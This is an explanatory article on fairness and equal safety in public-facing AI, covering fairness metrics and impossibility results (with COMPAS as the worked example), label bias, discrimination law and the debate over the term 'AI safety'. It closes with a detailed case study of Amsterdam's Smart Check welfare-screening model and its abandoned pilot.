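# Fairness and equal safety in AI systems that serve the public

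## What fairness and equal safety mean

In the study of artificial intelligence, fairness concerns how an automated system's decisions and mistakes affect different groups of people. Equal safety is the narrower idea that a system capable of hurting people should protect every group from harm equally well. Both matter most when people have no choice about the system, as with a claimant whose file is scored by software or a pedestrian on a street with self-driving cars.

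The systems discussed here are those that public bodies run, for example to screen benefit claims or match faces for the police; company systems on which public safety depends, especially driverless taxis; and general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when people use them as an information service. Fairness and equal safety depend on how the deployed system, the one in real use, affects the affected people, meaning everyone its decisions or errors reach, whether or not they chose to use it.

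Many of these systems exist to sort people, so different treatment is not unfair in itself. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning, argues that the wrong lies in systematic disadvantage. An employer who turned away left-handed applicants would be acting arbitrarily, but left-handed people do not face the same barrier when they look for a flat or a loan. People have faced barriers because of their race or sex in many parts of life at once, and children born into families that lost out start with less. This is the reason to compare groups, and to be more concerned about some groups than others.

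### Four outcomes and the ways to count them

A typical screening system gives each person a score and flags everyone whose score is above a threshold. The decision to flag or not flag someone can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. At least sometimes, somebody later finds out which one occurred.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted thing is false | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |
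| The predicted thing is true | False negative (FN) | True positive (TP) |

Every common measure of fairness is a fraction made from these four cells. An analyst calculates the fraction for each group and compares the results. The most debated example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked them against later arrests. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Scores run from 1 to 10; ProPublica treated 5 and above as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The percentages below are calculated from these counts, and N is the number of defendants in the group.

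| Measure | Calculation | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / N | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 37% | 41% |
| False positive share | FP / N | 22% | 14% |
| Share of true cases caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 72% | 52% |

Statistical parity means that the same share of each group is flagged, and COMPAS fails this test. Three other measures start with the number of people wrongly flagged and differ only in the denominator. The false positive rate divides by the number of people who should not have been flagged, the false discovery rate by the number who were flagged, and the false positive share by the size of the whole group. The choice of denominator determines which group appears to be treated worse. Black defendants who did not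 reoffend got a high score almost twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend, but among flagged defendants, the flag was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

ProPublica published the first of those comparisons in May 2016 as evidence of racial bias. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered with the second. Its *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding, arguing that the score was equally predictive for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants reoffended, whatever their race. Both sides' calculations were correct. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge sees only the score and wants to know how often a high one is correct, while a defendant who would not have reoffended wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway.

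The two quantities are easy to confuse. In its reply to the company, ProPublica described the 45 per cent as a share of "higher risk defendants", which would make it a false discovery rate, but it is a share of the people who did not reoffend.

### Why the measures collide

Researchers soon showed that no improvement short of near-perfection could have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied the measures together in one identity:

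FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV (the positive predictive value) is one minus the false discovery rate, and TPR is the share of true cases caught. The identity follows from the four cells alone. For each person the system flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people incorrectly. Multiplying this ratio by the number of people flagged correctly, which is TPR times the number of true cases, gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate, and the ratio of true cases to everyone else is p/(1 − p). With the COMPAS figures, 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 gives 0.45 for Black defendants, and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 gives 0.23 for white defendants.

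Suppose two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and in each group 60 per cent of a system's flags are right and it catches 70 per cent of the true cases. The identity then gives false positive rates of 47 and 20 per cent. Nobody can close this gap while keeping the other two measures equal, because the difference in base rates alone produces it. A system that catches any true cases can make all three measures equal only if it has no false positives, which makes the product zero in both groups.

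The COMPAS gap was somewhat wider than base rates alone would make it. If the other two measures had been equal, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times the white rate. It was 1.9 times, mainly because the score flagged a much larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

An agency could set a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through this option with the same two base rates. Lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent, equal to the other group's, while the system misses 26.6 per cent of the lower-base-rate group's true cases. By the identity, only about 54 per cent of the flags in that group would then be correct. Two people with the same score would also be treated differently because of their group, which raises a separate legal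 difficulty.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that a score of 30 per cent corresponds to a 30 per cent chance in both groups. The second is that true cases have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who are not true cases also have the same average score in each group. All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The theorem does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a panel of human judges would face the same limit.

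The theorem is proven, but how much it matters in practice is less settled. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that near-equality on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and Bynum, 2023) reports experiments on five real datasets in which many models came close to equality in false positives, false negatives and predictive value, within a small margin of error, even when base rates differed moderately. The two findings are compatible because the proof does not imply that a modest difference in base rates must cause a large difference in errors. An agency that says a wide gap between groups is mathematically unavoidable should therefore have to show that it looked for a model with a narrower one.

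Unequal base rates also cause problems for statistical parity, which requires a system to flag the same share of each group. That share equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If a system catches 70 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 20 per cent of everyone else in both groups, it will flag 45 per cent of a group with a base rate of 50 per cent and 35 per cent of a group with a base rate of 30 per cent. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends checking for unequal base rates before relying on parity. The false positive share, by contrast, is higher in the second group, where the system wrongly flags 14 per cent of people, compared with 10 per cent in the first, although the false positive rates are the same. Anyone who describes a screening model, such as the one Amsterdam built for welfare claims, as fair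 has to say which of these quantities they mean.

The choice of measure depends on what happens after a system flags someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a test that only triggers a second look, since missing someone is the serious mistake. For detention, it suggests equal false positive rates, because a false positive means a person is held unnecessarily. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, it puts calibration first. Chouldechova finds statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Parity is also practical to audit because it can be measured without knowing who was a true case. A welfare office that investigates only the claims it flags never learns how many of the others were wrong, so it cannot work out its false positive rate from those investigations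 alone.

General chatbots fit this scheme badly. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues point out that fairness depends on context, which a provider often does not know because the same model may draft a cover letter or summarise a medical file. They argue against a fixed rule on outputs, such as requiring each group's selection rates to be within 80 per cent of each other. They propose that providers disclose whom they supply, and that companies building products on the models test them close to the actual users.

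### What a score really predicts

These calculations take the base rates as given, but base rates are only as accurate as the records used to compute them. The COMPAS figures count arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference between 51 and 39 per cent partly reflects policing, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that difference in the scores it gives courts.

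Medicine provides a clear example of the problem. US health systems use commercial software to rank patients for care-management programmes, which have limited places and give people with complex needs extra attention before they get worse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study led by Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, found that in one widely used product, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software predicted future health costs and used them as a measure of need. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is appealing because it is in many datasets and needs no cleaning. But Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money was spent on them at the same level of illness and they looked healthier than they were. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients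 receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

Statisticians call this label bias, which occurs when the outcome recorded in the data is a skewed proxy for the outcome that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the care-management software as a well-known case. The software could have passed an audit that compared predicted with actual costs, at least on some measures of accuracy. The researchers found the bias by comparing its scores with signs of illness, such as uncontrolled disease, which the software was not designed to predict.

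### Four standards of equal safety

Comparing groups is simpler in one way when the harm is an injury or dangerous advice, because nobody has to predict anything about the person harmed. The comparison still needs a standard, and there are at least four to choose from.

- Equal harm per exposure: each group suffers the same rate of harm per trip, per question asked or per claim processed. Counting per exposure matters because a group that rides twice as often will have more injuries even if every trip is equally safe.
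- A minimum level for every group: no group's rate of harm may exceed a fixed ceiling, whatever the rates of the others.
- No group less safe than before: each group's rate is compared with its own rate under whatever the new system replaced.
- Priority for the worst protected: among the available designs, a gain for the group at greatest risk counts for more than an equal gain for a safer group.

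Suppose a new transport service cuts injuries per million trips from 10 to 2 in group A and from 20 to 8 in group B. Both groups are safer, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 injuries to 6, but group B's risk has risen from twice group A's to four times. The operator and a campaigner can therefore truthfully make opposite claims about whether the disparity has shrunk, depending on whether they use the difference or the ratio.

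The service fails the equal-harm standard both before and after, and whether it has moved closer depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Group B has just reached an acceptable level for the first time if the ceiling is 10 injuries per million, but not if it is 5. No group has become less safe. Judging whether the operator gave priority to the worst protected also requires knowing what else it could have built. If another design would have produced 4 injuries per million in group A and 6 in group B, the total would be the same with equal numbers of trips, and the priority standard would favour that design.

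Ratios need particular care when harm is rare. If group A's rate fell from 2 to 1 while group B's stayed at 8, the ratio would double again with no additional injuries. Differences, by contrast, can shrink even when the safer group's risk falls by a larger proportion. The new transport service cut the injury rate by 80 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B, yet the gap narrowed. Either figure should appear alongside the underlying rates.

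The example also shows why some philosophers distrust equality as a goal. The operator could close the gap by letting injuries in group A rise to 8. Nobody in group B would gain, and more people in group A would be hurt. Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making some people worse off for no one's benefit is good in one respect, which seems absurd. The objection also applies to fairness measures. A court in Broward County could have equalised the COMPAS false positive rates by wrongly flagging about 318 more white defendants, without wrongly flagging any fewer Black defendants.

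The usual reply is that few people think only equality matters. A rule against leaving any group less safe forbids levelling down, at least when the comparison includes the safety a group has already gained, and giving priority to the worst-protected group never provides a reason to level down. That reply works, but the gap is still worth measuring. One reason is that it is evidence that the less safe group could be better protected. If one group can travel at 2 injuries per million, an operator will struggle to argue that 8 is the best anyone can do for another.

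Withdrawing a system from everyone is not always levelling down, either. Raman and colleagues note that models for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, are often more accurate on lighter skin. Scrapping such a model would hurt patients with darker skin too if it still helps them. But if it misses their cancers and they go home reassured, they lose nothing when a clinic stops using it on them.

### What the law forbids

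None of these measures is a legal test by itself. Britain's Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. A good purpose does not excuse it, except in a few cases such as age discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an organisation applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

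Leaving race out of a model protects an agency from only the crudest form of the first charge. *Relative notions of fairness* explains how a decision maker can deliberately use a proxy, such as first name in place of sex, and why that is no better than using the characteristic itself. A rule with a legitimate purpose but an uneven effect is harder to judge. For example, an employer may require accountants to have a credential that one group holds more often than another, and the question is then whether the requirement serves the job. The same question applies to each input of a risk score and to the outcome it predicts.

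The prohibitions on direct and indirect discrimination can conflict. An agency that finds different false positive rates between groups may fear a claim of indirect discrimination. If it then sets a separate threshold for each group, it treats some people less favourably because of their group and risks a claim of direct discrimination.

Public bodies in Britain must also meet the public sector equality duty. When carrying out their functions, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty governs how an authority makes decisions and does not guarantee any particular result. A council that buys a screening model must consider its likely effect on different groups before using it, and cannot leave this assessment to the supplier. The duty applies to a private company only when it carries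 out a public function.

Disparate impact is a concept in US law similar to indirect discrimination, and federal departments have been abandoning it. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that opposed disparate impact rules and asked agencies not to enforce them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed on 23 July, and will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (Ma, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has also dropped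 the standard in a final rule (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

The education and health rules implement Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Their repeal is more than a change of emphasis, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI. If the agency does not act, a person harmed by a neutral rule has little recourse under that title. In employment, by contrast, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute itself in 1991, so a department cannot remove it by changing regulations. The loss is considerable for health algorithms. The makers of the care-management software chose a convenient measure that had an uneven effect, and nobody accused them of wanting to rank Black patients lower. Disparate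 impact rules can cover this sort of practice, which a test of intention usually misses.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

Some researchers object to discussing injustice under the heading of safety. Safety engineers have traditionally called a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the term has spread to new kinds of concern, namely systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms such as low mood. They decline to say whether this is progress. A broader concept encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have dealt with, but it also divides researchers, and the word stops guiding anyone's work if everything is a safety issue.

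The same two researchers and eight colleagues had taken a firmer line earlier that year in *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), which would extend safety to psychological harm but no further. Their main argument is practical. A safety engineer identifies a hazard, estimates how likely and how severe it is, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. Systemic harms build up slowly and depend on politics, culture and economics, so an engineer cannot assess them from a model's outputs. The researchers also argue that a broad definition overloads safety work, citing the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared it to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. People who worry about extinction make a similar complaint. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky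 asks for separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for getting banks to lend fairly.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad use. On their account, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and bias is such a harm. They care about the label because the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts, whom governments consult and which problems get attention. Developers' own rules lend this argument some support. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts a narrow definition, centred on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, because that definition now dominates the safety frameworks of leading AI companies and governs which risks trigger action there. A company can fully comply with such a framework without comparing how its product treats different groups.

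Much of the disagreement goes away once equal safety is separated from social justice in general. Comparing injuries per million trips in two neighbourhoods is ordinary safety engineering with one more variable. Wrong decisions are also closer to the narrow concept than the objection suggests. Fearnley and colleagues themselves mention systems that denied care to vulnerable families, accused people of debts they did not owe or led to wrongful arrests, and they accept that the victims probably suffered psychological harm. Such harm covers much of what critics of unfair algorithms complain about, but not a slow decline in trust in public institutions or a pattern of small disadvantages that never causes any one person measurable distress. The practical objection still applies to those problems until someone works out how to test for them.

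## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. The city aimed to make the model fair, chose a measure of fairness, and gave journalists enough of the results for outsiders to check the calculations. The model still failed its live trial, and people who followed the project closely disagree about why.

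### A fair alternative to a national scandal

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations left families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the whole government resigned in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) starts from this scandal. It came out of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

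Amsterdam had previously used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, and until 2007 its policy was to visit every applicant at home. When work on Smart Check began, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes turn up at their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people", said Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

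Amsterdam intended Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its staff showed. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

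### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each feature, or piece of information it uses, and sometimes for pairs of features. For example, a curve converts the number of addresses on file into points for or against suspicion. The model adds up the points and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, so staff can see what drove the result.

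The model had 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of registered addresses. The final version did not use gender, nationality or age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the official public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third, from a different department, decided on the benefit. A false positive could therefore lead to intrusive questions and a delayed payment, but it did not by itself lead to a refusal.

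The model's training data caused problems from the start. The city used about 3,400 past investigations, so the data covered only people it had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7 per cent of the city's beneficiaries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a civic AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to suspect that group.

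### The first model's errors

Lighthouse published the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The last two rows below follow from the other four.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
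| Base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Share of true cases caught | 59.2% | 44.4% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The COMPAS dispute involved the same pattern.

The base rates come from two published figures. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate cancels out the number of wrongly flagged people and leaves the share of the group that needed no investigation, which is 40.3 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 53.0 per cent for Dutch ones. The rest, about 60 and 47 per cent, is the base rate. Subtracting the false positive share from the share flagged gives the share the model flagged correctly, and dividing that by the base rate gives the last row.

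The results satisfy Chouldechova's identity. For non-Dutch applicants, 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 gives a false positive rate of 0.44, and for Dutch applicants, 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 gives 0.26. The first number in each product is the ratio of true cases to everyone else, which is 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Their false positive rate is 1.70 times as high, so the difference in base rates is enough to produce nearly all of the gap. The model also caught a larger share of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants, which raised their false positive rate, but its flags on them were correct more often, which lowered the rate by almost as much.

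The model could still be biased, because the base rates reflect what city staff decided about each case, and staff may have judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly. The rates of 60 and 47 per cent also seem to come from the training data rather than from the ordinary flow of applications.

### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share because it was concerned about how needless investigations affect people and wanted each group to bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The false positive share is also practical, because a city that knows the size of each group can calculate it by checking only the applications it flags.

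Choosing the false positive share also made the disparity look smaller. Among all applicants, non-Dutch people were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged. Among those whose applications needed no investigation, they were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged, which is the difference in false positive rates. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation, so a high base rate lowers it. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.70 per cent, with the base rates unchanged, the false positive rate would still have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. Someone who thinks the burden falls on individuals would have chosen the false positive rate.

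The city also found that the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It then checked its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

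The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct the bias against migrants. It used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training the model. The team gave cases worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not. It did the reverse for cases that had turned out not to be worth investigating.

In a simplified example, two groups are the same size, and 60 per cent of cases in the first and 47 per cent in the second carry the suspect label, so the overall rate is 53.5 per cent. The standard version of the technique gives each suspect case a weight of 53.5/60, or 0.89, in the first group and 53.5/47, or 1.14, in the second. The other cases get weights of 1.16 and 0.88. After weighting, both groups have a suspect rate of 53.5 per cent, and features that merely reveal which group someone belongs to are less useful to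 the model. Scoring a new application does not require the applicant's nationality, so everyone still faces the same threshold.

Reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, which was the city's chosen measure, and the model seemed 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But Lighthouse Reports found a wider difference in false discovery rates and a larger disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city later said that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

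When base rates differ, the theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but several gaps can still narrow together. Lighthouse therefore goes too far when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed and compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Suppose that, for every 1,000 applicants in each group, a better model found 50 more of the Dutch applications that needed investigation and wrongly flagged 12 fewer non-Dutch applicants. With the base rates unchanged, the gap in the share flagged would fall from 18.5 to 12.3 percentage points, the gap in false positive rates from 18.0 to 15.0, the gap in false positive shares from 4.0 to 2.8, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 to 2.8.

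Such a model would have to be more accurate, but reweighting adds no information about applicants. A city that only shifts weights or thresholds may well run into the trade-off that Lighthouse observed. Better data or better-chosen features could avoid it, and the experiments by Bell and Bynum suggest that near-equality on several measures is often possible. The harm to parents was not inevitable either, but the city did not measure it and so could not try to prevent it.

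### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on real applications, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag had consequences for the applicant.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was hardly any better at identifying cases that warranted investigation.

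The City of Amsterdam describes the project more favorably in its own overview, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that the number of false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This conflicts with Lighthouse's account, because a model that flags more people with the same hit rate must produce more false positives. Lighthouse's account is easier to check, since it published its code and the aggregate counts. But those counts came from the city, which ran the tests because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse says the model replaced them completely, which would have left the city with no direct comparison.

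### Why the bias reversed

The threshold explains much of the over-flagging. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspect gives scores that are too high for a population in which few are. As a rough calculation, suppose 7 per cent of live applications needed investigating and the training data were split evenly. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Adjusting for the live population multiplies those odds by 7/93, so the city would have been investigating people with about a 9 per cent chance of a real problem. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this, and it is probably right about the number of flags. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. Raising a threshold also changes the gap between groups, but whether the gap widens or narrows depends on how each group's scores are spread.

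A fall in the share of applicants who needed investigating would not by itself explain why the pilot wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. If the city equalised false positive shares in data with base rates of about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch applicants, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. In a live population where few people in either group need investigating, the false positive share is almost the same as the false positive rate, so the pilot should have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The applicants may have differed from those in the training data in some other way, such as their assets or housing, but nobody has shown which difference mattered.

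The labels could have produced the reversal. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator judges it wrong. If investigators looked harder at non-Dutch applicants and found more small errors, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrong, and the model would seem biased against Dutch applicants. The pilot's errors ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' errors, which is some evidence for this explanation. But city staff had also judged the flags in the earlier test, where the reweighted model looked balanced. For the labels to explain the reversal, investigators would have had to behave differently once their decisions counted, which is possible but untested.

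Chance could explain the higher rate of wrong flags for women. Suppose the 1,600 applications came equally from men and women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would then mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men, and a gap at least that large would appear about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated both alike. If the rate for men was 20 per cent, a gap of 22 per cent would appear by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The city also compared several groups, which made it more likely that at least one gap would appear by chance. The pilot therefore gave reason for concern about women but was probably too small to show whether the model was biased against them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months of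 testing.

### What benefit recipients said

Benefit recipients and their advocates had asked Amsterdam to drop Smart Check before the pilot began. They sat on the city's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city on welfare policy. City staff presented the model to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to discontinue the experiment. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

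Some of the council's objections were about the model's design. The version it saw used year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. (The 7 per cent that caseworkers flagged is higher because applications with honest mistakes can also need checking.) More broadly, the council objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

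The city answered the first objection by removing age and other variables that could discriminate, and says it took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The City of Amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the development phase. Participation was crucial to the list of features, but the city did not follow the council's advice to stop the project. De Koning doubted that any version would have won the council's support and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. Elected politicians also had little say. According to the Pulitzer Center, city council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

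Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might help migrants on average and still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, worse off. This would have been hard to detect in the pilot, because each narrower group contains fewer people and a gap is then harder to distinguish from chance. In November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project, partly because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk.

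The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, not long after Smart Check ended. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. It promises a new system and, until then, consultation with organisations that represent recipients.

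### How recipients and others see AI in welfare

Surveys can partly answer whether other people can speak for benefit recipients. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first survey, 987 Americans chose between a public servant who would decide a claim in eight weeks and an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 per cent more claims. They answered on a scale from 0, definitely the public servant, to 100, definitely the program.

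On average, respondents would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Benefit recipients were less willing than others to let the program decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale. The researchers also asked some people to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points, while recipients underestimated non-recipients' willingness by 4.8 points.

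The second survey tested this more carefully, with 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them receiving Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan's *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants earned an extra three pence for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Non-recipients still overestimated recipients' willingness by 4.2 points, while recipients' predictions about non-recipients were off by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing someone who did, made no clear difference. Telling people they could appeal to a human had no significant effect on their preferences either.

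A third survey asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs. Welfare recipients and non-recipients gave similar weight to wrongful rejections, but recipients gave only about half as much weight to speed as non-recipients did. An official who promotes a faster system to recipients may therefore overestimate how much they care about speed.

These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and the surveys do not show how people in Amsterdam would have voted. The surveys also described a program that decides claims faster and less accurately, whereas Smart Check chose whom to investigate and was meant to be more accurate than staff. Still, the differences are a reason not to use average public opinion, or the sympathy of people who have never claimed benefits, as a substitute for asking recipients. Amsterdam did ask them, but it had difficulty deciding what to do with an answer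 it did not want.

### Failure or successful test

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Critics thought the approach itself had failed. Amsterdam had consulted experts, picked a model that staff could understand, tested for bias and corrected what it found, and the result was still neither fair nor effective. De Zwart concludes that the fault lies in using data about past behaviour to judge what individual citizens will do, and that no adjustment can fix this. He would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague's suggestion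 that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

The more favourable reading is that the test worked as intended. The city tried the model for a few months on a limited number of applicants, measured the results against goals it had set in advance, and stopped when the model missed them. By contrast, the authorities in the childcare scandal kept making accusations for six years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, expects any workable system to require trial and error.

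The decision to stop is easy to defend on either reading, and it does not depend on the disputed evidence of bias. If Lighthouse is right that Smart Check caused more investigations and was barely better at choosing whom to investigate, it offered applicants nothing in return for the risk. The pilot is weaker evidence about fair AI in general because it tested one model, with a threshold that was probably wrong, on too few people to explain the reversal. It also does not vindicate the original plan, since the Participation Council had warned of discrimination and disproportionate intrusion more than a year earlier.

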